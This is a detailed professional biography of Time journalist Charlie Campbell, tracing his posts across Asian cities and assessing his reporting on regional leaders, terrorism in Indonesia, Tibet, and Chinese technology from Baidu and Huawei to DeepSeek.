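# Charlie Campbell, Time magazine journalist in Asia: a professional biography

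## Who is Charlie Campbell, and what posts has he held?

Charlie Campbell is a journalist who has covered Asia for the American news magazine Time since 2013. He has worked for the magazine in Hong Kong, Beijing, Shanghai and Singapore, and as of 2026 he is Editor at Large. He writes about politics, business and technology, and much of his work now covers Chinese AI companies.

Most public information about Campbell's career comes from short speaker biographies that conference organisers and similar bodies post. Few are dated, and some reuse each other's sentences. This chronology therefore starts from the two dated documents in which Time names his job, a staff letter from September 2018 and a masthead (staff list) from July 2026.

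### Early jobs

Campbell has an MA from the University of Glasgow. At Glasgow, as at the other old Scottish universities, an MA in an arts subject is normally a first degree, so his may not be a postgraduate degree. His biographies don't give the subject or year.

Campbell began reporting at the Argentina Independent, an English-language newspaper in Buenos Aires, and then worked for several local newspapers in East London, according to *Charlie Campbell*, an undated biography from World Media Group, an alliance of international news publishers. He described the same sequence of jobs in an interview with the podcast foreignpod, whose episode notes call the London years "blue collar" journalism.

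He next moved to Asia, where he started as a travel writer in Thailand and then worked for what World Media Group calls "exiled Burmese media". The World Economic Forum's biography, *Charlie Campbell*, identifies the employer as The Irrawaddy, a magazine about Myanmar and its neighbours. Myanmar journalists living in exile had set up its publishing group in 1993. The December 2012 issue of The Irrawaddy (2012) lists Campbell as a contributor and as one of two people on the copy desk, which checks and corrects articles before publication. This is the earliest firm date in his career. The magazine then had an office in Yangon, Myanmar's largest city, and a postal address in Chiang Mai in northern Thailand, and the staff list does not show which of the two he worked from.

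According to the foreignpod notes, Campbell joined Time as an intern in Hong Kong at the age of 31. He was older than most news magazine interns and, unusually for one, had already worked on three continents. His speaker biographies omit the internship, and the World Economic Forum's lists him as joining in 2013 as a reporter. The Irrawaddy still listed him as staff in December 2012, so the internship probably took place around the end of that year or during 2013. If so, he was born in 1981 or 1982.

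### Posts at Time

| Place | Title | Best available dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hong Kong | Intern, then reporter, later associate editor | About 2013 to at least May 2014 |
| Beijing | Correspondent | Began between May 2014 and September 2018, perhaps by late 2016 |
| Shanghai | East Asia Correspondent, later East Asia Bureau Chief | Began after 14 September 2018; ended between 2021 and 2023 |
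| Singapore | Correspondent | By 2023 |
| Singapore | Senior correspondent | By 2024 |
| City not given | Editor at Large | Began between 2024 and July 2026 |

In Hong Kong, Campbell helped run the overnight breaking news on Time's website and reported on South-East Asia. Hong Kong is twelve or thirteen hours ahead of New York, so staff there can update an American site during the American night. He rose to associate editor, a middle rank that at most publications involves editing other people's articles as well as writing. The World Economic Forum's biography gives no end date for this post, but it lists stories he covered from Hong Kong: an election in Cambodia, the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 and the military coup in Thailand. The aircraft vanished in March 2014 and the Thai army took power that May, so he still held the Hong Kong job in the late spring of 2014.

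The same biography ends with him as Time's correspondent in Beijing, a reporting job whose title alone gives no authority over other staff. The date of this move is the least certain in the chronology. He made it at some point in the more than four years between the Thai coup and September 2018, when Time announced that he was about to leave Beijing.

His bylines help a little in dating his move to Beijing. Fortune's author page, *Charlie Campbell*, lists articles from November 2016 to December 2017. Most concern China, including the opening that Donald Trump's withdrawal from a Pacific trade pact gave Beijing, the spending power of gay Chinese consumers, the Chinese beer market, and an American envoy's account of Xi Jinping's pressure on North Korea. The earliest is credited to "Charlie Campbell, TIME", so he was writing as a Time journalist whose work Fortune also ran. The subjects are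 consistent with his living in Beijing, but a reporter in Hong Kong could have written the same articles, and the list has no datelines to show where he reported them. Late 2016 is therefore only a reasonable guess for the latest date of the move.

On 14 September 2018, Edward Felsenthal, then Time's editor, announced new hires and promotions in a letter to staff (TIME, 2018). He named Campbell East Asia Correspondent "with his forthcoming move from Beijing to Shanghai" and put him in charge of coverage of China, Japan and Korea. Campbell was therefore still in Beijing at the time, and the letter gives no date for his arrival in Shanghai.

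At some point his title in Shanghai changed to East Asia Bureau Chief. A bureau chief runs a news organisation's office in a city or region. It is hard to tell how much his job changed, because the 2018 letter had already given him the lead on the region's coverage. World Media Group's page uses "East Asia Correspondent" in its heading and "East Asia Bureau Chief" in its text, while later biographies call the old job "China Bureau Chief". These seem to be different names for one post, though the post may have grown. None of the descriptions gives the number of people in the Shanghai office, so the title is better evidence of which region he was responsible for than of how many people he managed.

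The latest evidence of Campbell in the Shanghai post is an undated World Media Group biography, which says he joined Time "eight years ago". It mentions a cover story on the COVID-19 pandemic, so it dates from 2020 or later. Counting eight years from 2013 puts it in 2021, or possibly early 2022.

This biography introduces a list of cover stories with the words "most recently", but a cover story in one of these biographies shows only the earliest date at which the text could have been written. Bay of Bengal Conversation's *Charlie Campbell*, a biography for a conference in Bangladesh, has the same list after the same words, although by then Campbell had moved to Singapore and had a new title. Whoever prepared it had updated his job and left the rest of the old text unchanged.

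Campbell was in Singapore by 2023, so he left Shanghai sometime between 2021 and 2023. The Milken Institute is an American think tank that hosts business conferences. Its speaker page for a 2023 event, *Charlie Campbell*, describes him as a Time correspondent in Singapore who covers business, technology and geopolitics across Asia and has spent ten years at the magazine. The institute's *Charlie Campbell* page for a 2024 event calls him a "senior correspondent" and gives 11 years. Both pages imply that he joined in 2013, which matches the World Economic Forum's date. This match is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because the institute notes that speakers supply their own biographies and that it does not verify them.

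Time therefore promoted him to senior correspondent in 2023 or 2024, unless the earlier page shortened his title. A senior correspondent has a higher rank and more experience than a correspondent but does the same work. In July 2026, Time had nine senior correspondents and four correspondents.

Those numbers come from TIME's *Masthead* (2026), last updated on 21 July 2026, which lists Campbell in neither group. He is one of four Editors at Large, with Jeffrey Kluger, Belinda Luscombe and Karl Vick, all long-serving Time writers. An Editor at Large is a senior journalist who does not belong to one desk or beat. The job need not involve editing other people's work, and Campbell has continued to write articles in the role.

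He may have had the title by the start of 2026. It appears beside his name on *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (2026), his interview with the head of a Chinese search and AI company, which Time published on 25 January. But Time modified the page in August 2026, and news sites often fill in an author's details from a current profile, so the page may show the title he had in August rather than in January. It is safest to say that he was promoted between the 2024 Milken event and the July masthead.

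Editor at Large is the best answer for Campbell's title in late 2026, based on evidence from July and August of that year. His city is less certain. The masthead gives no locations, and the last biographies that place him in Singapore still call him a senior correspondent, so he may have moved since.

Descriptions of Campbell as Time's China and East Asia correspondent are out of date. They fit the years between the 2018 letter and his move to Singapore, when Time had put him in charge of coverage of China, Japan and Korea. By 2023 he was describing his field as business, technology and geopolitics across Asia, and there is no region in his current title.

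### The author of *Scapegoat*

Readers sometimes credit Campbell with *Scapegoat: A History of Blaming Other People*, which Overlook Duckworth published in 2012, but its author is almost certainly a different Charlie Campbell. Two reviews, Library Journal's *Scapegoat* and The National's *Scapegoats and deceivers*, identify the author as a former books editor of the Literary Review, a London magazine, and the second adds that he used to run its Bad Sex in Fiction award. *Charlie Campbell*, a profile of the author by the Bent Agency, a literary agency, says that he lives in London and captains the Authors Cricket Club, which he has led in more than 130 consecutive matches. The Time journalist was on the staff of a Myanmar magazine in 2012 and then worked in four Asian cities, which is hard to reconcile with the author's life in London, and his own biographies mention neither the Literary Review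 nor cricket. The two are easy to confuse because both have worked in the London press and the author has written for Time Out, a listings magazine with no connection to Time. None of these sources states that there are two Charlie Campbells, so this is an inference from their different careers. The Time journalist has probably not published a book, since his biographies mention none and speakers rarely leave out a book they have written.

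## What has he reported on in Asia besides technology?

Besides technology, Campbell has mostly written long articles based on a single interview, usually with the leader of an Asian country. He has also written about terrorism in Indonesia and New Zealand, and about Chinese politics and society. The biography text shared by World Media Group and Bay of Bengal Conversation also credits him with a cover story on COVID-19 and interviews with Prayuth Chan-ocha of Thailand and Imran Khan of Pakistan, both prime ministers at the time. It gives no titles or dates for these pieces.

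### The two Koreas

Campbell has profiled South Korean leaders at least four times. *The Negotiator* (2017), reported from Seoul for the issue of 15 May, introduced Moon Jae-in, who wanted to talk to North Korea, just before voters elected him president. To show how badly contact between the two sides could go, Campbell opened with a 1976 dispute over pruning a tree in the demilitarised zone, in which North Korean soldiers killed two American officers with axes.

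Time put Moon on its cover again in June 2021, when he had less than a year left in office and his diplomacy with the North had stalled. Campbell almost certainly wrote this profile too. It quotes Vincent Brooks, a retired American general, and Harvard's Belfer Center names Campbell as the Time journalist who interviewed Brooks about North Korea that month.

Moon Jae-in, then South Korea's president, described the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, as "very honest" and said Kim did not want his children to carry the burden of nuclear weapons. Campbell countered that Kim had murdered an uncle and a half-brother, and that a UN inquiry had accused his government of crimes against humanity. A formerly high-ranking North Korean defector told Campbell that Kim felt betrayed by Moon and would not meet him again. Moon disagreed and suggested offering vaccines to restart talks. He left office in May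 2022 without another summit with Kim, as the defector had predicted.

Moon's office displayed the cover on its website, and his critics mocked it for that. The Asia Business Daily quoted Jang Bu-seung, a former South Korean diplomat, who called the article "essentially a highly critical piece" and took it to mean that Moon's North Korea policy had completely failed. Campbell was a little less harsh, since he also credited Moon with helping to pull the region back from the edge of war in 2018. But Jang was right about the general tone, as Campbell ended by suggesting that Moon's legacy might be the realisation that nobody could solve the problem.

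By 2025 South Korea had removed another president, Yoon Suk Yeol, for declaring martial law. Campbell's *Lee Jae-myung Aims to Steer South Korea Past Its Moment of Crisis* came out days before the 3 June election and contained the only interview that Lee, the front-runner, gave during the campaign. They met at his party's headquarters in Seoul, where Lee pulled down his collar to show the scar from a knife attack the year before. Lee praised Donald Trump's negotiating skills. About 70% of the public supported South Korean nuclear weapons, but Lee opposed them because he thought Japan and others would then build their own. Asked whether he would help defend Taiwan, he said he would consider it when aliens were about to invade the earth.

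Campbell was sceptical of Lee's economic ideas. He called some of Lee's past proposals trite and the theory behind his plan for cash handouts debunked, and he doubted that Lee could carry out structural reform. He also went to a rally for a rival candidate, where a 24-year-old supporter complained that Lee's idea of equality favoured women.

Lee won, and Campbell interviewed him again for *Rebooting South Korea* (2025), in the 29 September issue. It was Lee's only interview with Western media since taking office. Lee was still courting Trump, and said Trump would deserve the Nobel Peace Prize if there were concrete progress with North Korea. But according to Daum News' *Korea's President Lee tells TIME he 'would have been impeached'*, he also said that giving in to Trump's trade demands would have cost him the presidency.

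### The Kishida headline

Campbell's profile of Prime Minister Fumio Kishida led to a protest from the Japanese government. Kishida was due to host a summit of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, in his home city of Hiroshima in May 2023. Tsuji (2023), in *Why was the headline changed*, an article for the Japanese newsroom Tansa, used government emails to reconstruct how Time got its interview. Campbell asked for it on 6 February, proposed a cover story timed for the summit, and attached 18 questions. On 28 April he and a photographer had an hour with Kishida at the official residence in Tokyo, including 20 minutes for pictures. The next day, Kishida's office asked to buy 100 copies.

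In the article, Campbell described Japan's largest military build-up since the Second World War, with defence spending due to reach 2% of GDP by 2027. Kishida told him he wanted to prevent another Hiroshima. But Campbell also interviewed Setsuko Thurlow, who survived the atomic bombing there at 13 and later campaigned for nuclear disarmament. She said Kishida had deceived people when he promised to work for a world without nuclear weapons.

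Japan's government complained about Time's online headline, which first said that Kishida was "turning a once pacifist Japan into a military power". After Japanese officials met Time staff in New York on 9 May, the magazine changed the headline to say that he was giving Japan "a more assertive role on the global stage". The foreign ministry objected that the original did not accurately convey Kishida's remarks on defence, The Japan Times (2023) reported. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Protests Headline of Time Magazine Interview with Kishida* (2023), the foreign minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, also said that the headline did not match the content, though he seemed satisfied with the article as a whole. It was too late to change the printed cover, which described Kishida as wanting to "abandon decades of pacifism".

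The ministry's objection was reasonable, because Kishida never told Campbell that he wanted Japan to be a military power. But the first headline was close to how the article described his policy. Even under the new headline, Time kept a summary line saying that Kishida wants to make Japan a "military power", and Campbell wrote that Kishida was giving Japan a military presence to match its economy. Editors usually write headlines, so the wording may not have been Campbell's. Tsuji asked Campbell and his editor, Sam Jacobs, how the change came about, and neither replied.

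### The Philippines, Myanmar and Taiwan

In 2016, many news outlets were calling Rodrigo Duterte, the incoming president of the Philippines, the Donald Trump of Asia. Campbell wrote an article for Time arguing that they were wrong. Coconuts, a news site that covers Asian cities, then interviewed him about the article and his encounters with Duterte. Campbell also wrote the cover story of Time's Asian edition of 23 May, as reported in GMA News' *Duterte, 'The Punisher,' on the cover of TIME Magazine Asia*. The story set out to explain why Filipinos had elected Duterte.

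Campbell worked for a Myanmar magazine before he joined Time, and his biographies mention extensive reporting on the country's transition to democracy, which the army ended with a coup in February 2021. In September 2026 he published *Myanmar's Dictator Wants to Rebuild Ties With the West* (2026), an interview with Min Aung Hlaing, the general who led the coup and whom Time describes as a dictator. It was the general's first interview with Western media since he took power, and he used it to argue for renewed engagement while the civil war continued.

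Campbell has also recently covered local politics. On 24 November 2026 Time published *'They Never Stop'*, his interview with Puma Shen, a candidate for mayor of Taipei. They discussed Chinese "cognitive warfare", meaning efforts to influence what people in Taiwan believe. Shen argued that closer communities and a strong technology industry would help the city prepare for threats from China.

### Terrorism in Indonesia and New Zealand

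Campbell's most detailed story about someone outside politics is *ISIS Unveiled*, published by TIME in early 2017. It profiles Dian Yulia Novi, a 27-year-old Indonesian who planned to blow herself up at the presidential palace in Jakarta. Police arrested her with a pressure-cooker bomb in December 2016. Campbell interviewed her in prison and traced how she came to plan the attack.

Dian had worked as a maid in Singapore and then at a retirement home in Taiwan, where she worked long hours, earned more money and had a new smartphone. She began writing to Facebook accounts that supported jihad. A woman in Syria replied, and Dian met Nur Solihin through her and other sympathisers. He was looking for a woman to carry out a bombing. They married over the messaging app Telegram before meeting in person. An Indonesian fighting with ISIS in Syria chose the target.

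Campbell concluded that the internet was effective for recruitment, but that established jihadist networks still organised the attacks. Many of their leading figures came from Solo in central Java. He visited Al-Mukmin, an Islamic boarding school there where nine people linked to the 2002 Bali bombings had studied. Its head, Abdul Rahim, told him that the school had nothing to do with terrorism and rejected ISIS, but added that there might be "one or two good things" about the group's members. Campbell wrote that he did not find this reassuring.

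His interviewees disagreed about how responsible Dian was. Siti Dorojatul Aliah, a researcher who had interviewed more than 50 female jihadists, saw such women as victims because men planned the attacks and picked the targets. Dian described herself as a volunteer and said she would be willing to bomb a target abroad.

Campbell was careful to say that Indonesians were not unusually prone to extremism. About two in every million were fighting for ISIS in Syria, compared with 40 in every million Belgians. But he warned that in a country of 250 million people, even a small rise could be disastrous. Some of his other numbers deserve more caution, especially one scholar's estimate that Indonesia had two million ISIS followers, which Campbell repeated without explaining what counted as a follower.

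Dian was three months pregnant when they met, and Campbell thought the pregnancy had probably saved her from a death sentence. The Jakarta Post (2017) reported that a Jakarta court sentenced her to seven and a half years in prison that August. She was the first woman in Indonesia to be convicted over a suicide bomb plot.

Two years later Campbell was the first of eleven people credited on *Hatred and Healing* (2019), Time's cover story about the shootings at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which killed at least 50 people. With so many names, it is impossible to tell which parts were his. The story opened with the argument that white supremacy had become nearly as serious a threat to Western societies as Islamist terrorism, and drew even more strength from the internet. The extract in TIME's *With an attack on a peaceful nation* (2019) supports this with the attack's international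 character, since the killer was a widely travelled Australian who struck in New Zealand and broadcast the shootings on Facebook.

### China and Tibet

Campbell reported his longest article on Chinese policy towards religion from India. In February 2019 he travelled from Shanghai to Dharamsala, the Himalayan town where the Dalai Lama lives in exile, and interviewed him for 90 minutes. TIME published the article, *The Dalai Lama Has Been the Face of Buddhism for 60 Years*, on 7 March, ten days before the 60th anniversary of the Dalai Lama's escape from Tibet.

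Campbell found that the Dalai Lama's influence was shrinking as China's grew. No world leader had met him since 2016, while Beijing had spent $3 billion on turning the Buddha's birthplace in Nepal into a luxury pilgrimage site. China was also preparing to choose his successor. In 1995, Chinese officials took away the boy whom the Dalai Lama had named as Panchen Lama, the second-highest figure in Tibetan Buddhism, and installed another. Campbell thought it highly likely that the Communist Party would pick the next Dalai Lama too. The Dalai Lama told him that the decision should belong to Tibetans, and that the institution could end.

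In the article, Campbell also reported China's argument that it had raised living standards in Tibet, and wrote that the old kingdom had been poor and brutal, with a life expectancy of 36. He described exiles who were choosing to return, including a man who had sold a business in Switzerland to open a brewery in a Tibetan area of China. The Dalai Lama said he had no objection. In an editor's note, TIME (2019) quoted Campbell as saying that the Dalai Lama "didn't show an iota of bitterness".

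His shorter pieces on China include an April 2016 report in Fortune on Xi Jinping telling Communist Party members to be "unyielding Marxist atheists". A January 2017 article linked gay consumers' spending to the campaign for LGBT rights. TIME also lists a May 2017 article whose headline stated that Beijing was winning the battle to control the South China Sea.

### How he reports

Campbell usually meets the people he writes about in person, but for the 2021 profile of Moon, written during the pandemic, he spoke to him by video while a photographer was in the room. Time often credits local journalists who helped Campbell, such as Febriana Firdaus in Indonesia and Stephen Kim, who worked on both the Moon profile and the 2025 article about Lee's campaign.

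Campbell tends to open with a scene and let his subject make a case, then bring in people who doubt it. This matters because leaders often agree to an interview when they have something to gain, as Kishida did when he had a summit to promote and Lee did when he had an election to win. Campbell sometimes returns to the same experts, such as Sean O'Malley, a political scientist in Busan who was sceptical about Moon in 2021 and about Lee in 2025.

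Access to leaders can take months of formal requests, as it did with Kishida. The prison interview with Dian came about less predictably, through a "series of strange turns", according to the notes to Campbell's foreignpod interview. He also told the podcast about a human trafficking story he didn't manage to get.

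## How did Chinese technology enter his reporting?

Technology was a small part of Campbell's work in China at first. Fortune lists ten of his articles from April 2016 to December 2017 and files only two under technology. One reported that Chinese gamers felt left out of the launch of Pokémon Go, and the other was about internet censorship.

### The Great Firewall

Campbell's *The Architect of China's Great Firewall Was Himself Blocked by the Firewall* came out on 6 April 2016. Fang Binxing created the Great Firewall, the system the Chinese government uses to control what people can see online. During a talk in Harbin, he tried to open a South Korean website and the firewall blocked him. He got around it in front of his audience with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a server elsewhere. Campbell took the incident from Ming Pao, a Hong Kong newspaper, and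 added his own reporting on why the state tolerated VPNs. Mark Natkin, the founder of a Beijing research firm, told him the government knew that businesses and universities needed foreign information.

China had blocked Time's own website that week, after a cover story on Xi Jinping by Hannah Beech, then the magazine's East Asia bureau chief. It had also blocked The Economist, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Campbell wrote that journalists in China typically have a few VPNs, and joked that he might have implicated himself. His byline was from Beijing, so he was probably living there by April 2016, earlier than the late-2016 articles alone suggest.

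### Robin Li and Baidu

Campbell's first big technology profile was of Robin Li, co-founder of Baidu, China's largest search engine. The online magazine ChinaFile lists it under 18 January 2018 with the headline "Baidu's Robin Li Is Helping China Win the 21st Century" and reproduces its opening. In 1992, when Li was a "tongue-tied Chinese student" applying to study computer graphics in the United States, a professor asked him whether China had computers. The question embarrassed him, but he could laugh about it by the time he met Campbell.

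Time put Baidu's Robin Li on the cover of its Asian edition as "The Innovator". In *Time Asia cover labels Baidu's Li 'The Innovator'*, an article for the state-run newspaper China Daily, Yao (2018) stated that Li was the first Chinese IT entrepreneur on the magazine's cover. *Robin Li* (2018), from Pandaily, a news site about Chinese technology, made the same claim and gave Baidu's public relations team some of the credit.

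Li's main argument was that Chinese companies can collect more examples for AI programs to learn from, because China has more internet users than any other country. AI programs generally improve with more examples. Yao reported that Li thought Baidu could use this advantage to dominate the world market for AI. The company had recently spent nearly $1.2 billion on research and development, most of it on AI, and was working on driverless cars and voice assistants. But Li was making the case for his own company, and more users do not guarantee better AI. Records of what people type into a search engine, for example, are of little help in training a driverless car to recognise pedestrians.

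Li was frank about censorship. *A Positive Position*, a Milestone Magazine profile of Li that draws on Campbell's interview, quotes him as saying, "If certain things are deemed illegal, then it's illegal, and we should block it." He said internet companies would always prefer to be free of regulation, but that this was impractical and would not be good for the country. He also wanted China to make it easier for foreigners to start companies there. Li could easily support this because Google had already left China and Baidu had about 80% of the search market.

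### The AI farms of Guizhou

In early 2019, Time published Campbell's *‘AI Farms’ Are at the Forefront of China’s Global Ambitions*, in which he returned to the idea that China could win through data. He used "AI farm" to mean a workplace where many people label data for AI companies. He reported the article from Bainiaohe Digital Town, a technology park in the hills of Guizhou, a poor province in south-western China. One of the article's photographs dates from 4 December 2018.

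Data labelling means marking up images, sound or text by hand so that an AI system can learn from them. To train software for a driverless car, workers label the buses, pavements and pedestrians in many street pictures. The software then predicts what is in each picture, and its settings change slightly whenever its prediction differs from the worker's label. After enough rounds, it can find a bus in a picture that nobody has labelled. For voice recognition, workers listen to unclear speech and type what the speaker meant.

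Yin You, a 20-year-old student, did this work for eight hours a day at a company called Mengdong Technology. He labelled about 300 pictures on an average day. He had once tagged 14,000 cars in a single shift, which was presumably a much simpler task. The company needed two days to train someone in basic tagging and a week for 3D pictures.

Campbell wrote that Yin's pay of about $450 a month was significantly more than a typical assembly-line worker's, but did not give the factory wage. Yin shared a room with eight colleagues. His parents were migrant labourers who moved between farms, building sites and factories, and he called himself "a migrant worker in AI". He found the job less tiring than carrying bricks, but had become so sick of screens that he no longer played video games.

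Many of the workers came from the college next door, which taught about 4,000 students from poor rural families. A three-year degree cost $1,500, and from their second year students could work at Mengdong or another company in the park to help pay for it. *Tilling the Data Farms of Guizhou*, published by the Shanghai-based news site Sixth Tone, separately described hundreds of vocational students labelling data there after class. Campbell had found an early example of a practice that spread well beyond one company. A later Sixth Tone report found that data labelling had become a way to reduce poverty in less developed parts of China, and described young mothers starting work after dropping their children off at school.

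Mengdong's executives saw cheap labour as a national advantage. Hu Dingxiang, a project manager, told TIME that the company paid a tenth of what its overseas competitors paid for labour, and that the United States could not compete. Campbell did not check this claim against the competitors' wages. The advantage is also smaller than it seems, because American companies can send labelling work to poor countries too. Sheng Hua, the chief executive, compared China's data to the Middle East's oil.

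Campbell did include an objection from unnamed experts, who thought China overestimated the importance of data volume and pointed out that Silicon Valley still had the best algorithms. He replied that government money might change that, and noted that Chinese companies had received nearly half of the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2017, more than American ones for the first time. The reply was reasonable, but it effectively conceded the experts' point, since it relied on money for better algorithms and not on the amount of data.

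Mengdong also sold services that had little to do with training AI. One employee monitored social media for criticism of the company's clients, which she and other paid commenters then buried under positive remarks. Sheng openly described this as helping clients "to handle the crisis". He also ran a project that made virtual-reality propaganda for Communist Party organisations across China.

Campbell linked the paid comments to a Chinese state practice. He cited a 2016 study by academics at three American universities, which estimated that Beijing was behind 448 million social media comments a year. He wrote that AI had huge potential to take over this work. People were still writing the comments at Mengdong, though, so his claim about AI was a prediction.

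The article misdates China's national AI plan, which aims to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. It says the government issued the plan "last year", but the plan dates from July 2017, as Milestone Magazine states. "Last year" would have been right when Campbell was in Guizhou in December 2018, and probably nobody updated it before publication. Yao dated the plan too early, to July 2016.

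### Huawei and the contest with the United States

The rivalry between China and the United States was mostly background in the AI farms article, but it became the main subject of Campbell's *Inside the Controversial Company Helping China Control the Future of the Internet* (23 May 2019). Eight days earlier, the Trump administration had put Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, on a list of companies that American firms need a special licence to do business with. Campbell called the dispute a "tech cold war". He wrote that the race to build 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, was the most consequential fight for technological supremacy since the race to the moon, and that the United States seemed to be losing it.

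He had good evidence that Huawei was ahead. Its equipment was typically 30% cheaper than its rivals', it was about 18 months ahead of them in its ability to build networks, and no specialist American company could build a 5G network at all. The comparison with the moon race was much weaker because it depended on forecasts of what 5G would lead to, including the possibility that the next Apple or Microsoft would be Chinese.

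The American government worried mainly about spying, but it had not been able to prove that Huawei deliberately built "back doors", hidden ways to access private data, into its equipment. A British oversight board had found serious flaws in the company's software, but no evidence that the Chinese state was responsible for them. Campbell still thought there was good reason to be wary, because a 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to help with state intelligence work.

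Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told Campbell in his Shenzhen office that he would rather go to prison than install back doors. Asked whether he was loyal to the Communist Party, of which he is a member, he replied: "I am loyal to my customers." Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, doubted that Huawei would have much room to refuse a party order. Segal seems more convincing, because Ren could speak only for his own intentions and the state might not let him act on them.

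Campbell began and ended the article on the Montana wheat farm of Dennis Honrud, who relied on a mobile tower with Huawei equipment. The local network's chief executive said replacing all its Huawei equipment would cost $50 million. Campbell used the farm to show that a ban would be expensive for Americans too, especially in rural areas, where small networks might not survive it.

### Surveillance

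Six months later, Campbell wrote about how the Chinese state used technology at home, in *'The Entire System Is Designed to Suppress Us'* (2019). He started in Chongqing, which had 2.58 million surveillance cameras, about one for every six people. Some residents liked them. A guard had used the cameras to find one woman's lost purse, and a shopkeeper who had caught a thief with her own cameras wanted more.

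The title is a quotation from Bakitali Nur, a fruit and vegetable exporter from Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where the authorities had sent an estimated one million people, most of them Muslims, to detention camps. Police arrested him because they were suspicious of his business trips abroad. He told Campbell that he spent a year in a room with seven other prisoners, and that they had to sit still for 17 hours at a time while four cameras recorded them. After his release, a policeman phoned him whenever he approached his front door.

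Campbell saw some of this system himself. When a facial-recognition booth at a market in Hotan, in southern Xinjiang, struggled with his face, women from China's Han majority queuing behind him told the operator to let him through because he was not a Uighur. He also described a police app that flagged people for questioning if they grew a beard or often went to the mosque. But he went beyond this evidence when he wrote that many people in Xinjiang had been "arrested, tried and convicted by computer algorithm". The app shows that software helped choose suspects, but not that it decided whether they were guilty.

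Campbell described how social credit, a Chinese system of rewards and penalties for people's behaviour, worked in the city of Rongcheng. Residents started with 1,000 points. They lost five for fighting with neighbours and ten for not cleaning up after a dog, and gained five for giving blood. Those whose scores fell too low could not get a loan or book high-speed train tickets.

Later research supports much of this picture but suggests the system is less unusual than it seemed. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a summary from a Stanford University research centre, examines a city of one million people with 389 scoring rules. Existing laws and regulations covered 66% of the offences. The other rules extended the local government's power into moral and social life, as Campbell had warned, but the system monitored government employees more closely than ordinary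 citizens.

Campbell treated surveillance as a problem outside China too. He mentioned police use of facial recognition in London, New Delhi and the United States, and a finding that such software was much less accurate for women of colour than for white men. He also interviewed Huang Yongzhen, whose Beijing company Watrix sold software that identifies people by how they walk, and who told him that "we just provide the technology". Robin Li had taken a similar view of censorship the year before, leaving the state to decide what Baidu should block.

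### TSMC and chips

By autumn 2021, Campbell's coverage of the technology contest had shifted from mobile networks to computer chips. He profiled Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design. It controlled more than half of that market and, by some estimates, over 90% of the market for the most advanced chips. A worldwide shortage had forced carmakers to slow or stop production, and they blamed TSMC. Its chairman, Mark Liu, told TIME that some customers were hoarding chips. His staff had compared data to work out which customers really needed chips, and he had delayed orders from the rest.

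The United States wanted more domestic chip factories, and TSMC had agreed to build one in Arizona. Liu said it did so because of "political nudges on our customers" and argued that moving production would not make supplies more secure. Campbell used a calculation to show how difficult chips are to manufacture. Making one takes about 1,500 steps, so even if each step works 99.9% of the time, only about 22% of chips are usable (0.999^1,500). A small difference in the water or air at a new factory could therefore ruin a large part of its output.

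Campbell largely agreed with Liu and called the push for local factories a craze driven by politics. But TSMC had an interest in this argument, because it benefited from the world's dependence on its factories in Taiwan. Even an expensive factory in Arizona, a little behind the latest technology, would also be useful to the United States if China attacked Taiwan. Liu called the threat of invasion "overblown", but Oriana Skylar Mastro, a specialist on China's military at Stanford, told TIME that Taiwan's chip industry might make the island a more tempting target.

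The TSMC profile mentioned AI only briefly, mostly in describing Liu's hopes that it would improve weather forecasts and cancer diagnosis by 2030. Two years later, ChatGPT had made AI a much bigger subject, and Time included Robin Li in its 2023 list of influential people in the field. Its short profile of him covers ERNIE Bot, Baidu's answer to ChatGPT, and American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The profile has no byline, so Campbell may not have written it, but he interviewed Li again for an article published in January 2026.

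## What has he reported on DeepSeek and the US-China AI contest?

In January 2025 the little-known Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that rivalled the ones behind ChatGPT. The United States had tried to prevent this by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of those chips, lost about $600 billion in market value. China's progress in AI became one of Campbell's main subjects.

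### DeepSeek's chips and costs

Campbell profiled DeepSeek's founder in *Liang Wenfeng* (2025), a one-paragraph essay for that April's Time 100, the magazine's annual list of the people it considers most influential. He wrote that DeepSeek had matched ChatGPT "while using just a fraction of the bleeding-edge chips" that Nvidia produces. He stated this as fact, although it was DeepSeek's own account.

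He was more careful in *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future*, a long feature that Time published on 27 January 2026. He described R1 as "purporting" to use a fraction of the chips and called such claims "hotly contested". But later in the feature he wrote, without caveat, that DeepSeek could create V3, the model on which it built R1, for $6 million.

DeepSeek explained that figure in its technical report on V3, published in December 2024. Training took about 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.576 million. This covers the final training of V3, including the last stages of tuning. DeepSeek says in the report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, the price of buying the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into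 R1.

Campbell compared the $6 million with the tens of billions of dollars that Meta had put into AI "with few tangible results". The comparison is unfair because Meta's total includes research, staff and data centres, while DeepSeek's covers only one model's final training. It appears in a paragraph about the opinions of Zhu Song-chun, an AI professor in Beijing, so readers could attribute it to Zhu. But Campbell had used almost the same words in a question to Robin Li of Baidu, which suggests that the comparison was his own.

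### The second interview with Robin Li

Campbell met Li in November 2025, during Baidu's annual conference in Beijing, and Time published an edited transcript the following January. In 2018 Li had argued that China's huge number of internet users would give it better AI. In the 2025 interview he talked mostly about applications, meaning products that use AI to do a particular job.

Li told Campbell that he did not think much about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match humans at virtually any intellectual task. He doubted that one model could ever be the best at everything. Baidu trained its own model, Ernie, for the jobs it cared about, such as writing sales scripts for computer-generated presenters selling goods in live videos. Li thought it unhealthy that chips captured most of the value in AI, while models captured perhaps a tenth as much and applications even less.

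Campbell asked whether China had broken free of American chips. Li said it had not, and that China was "two, three generations behind". He thought the gap in models was much smaller and said he was not so worried about the restrictions, though he would very much like to have Nvidia's best chips. He acknowledged that Chinese companies had to make their models efficient because they could not get the most advanced chips, so his preference for applications is partly a matter of necessity.

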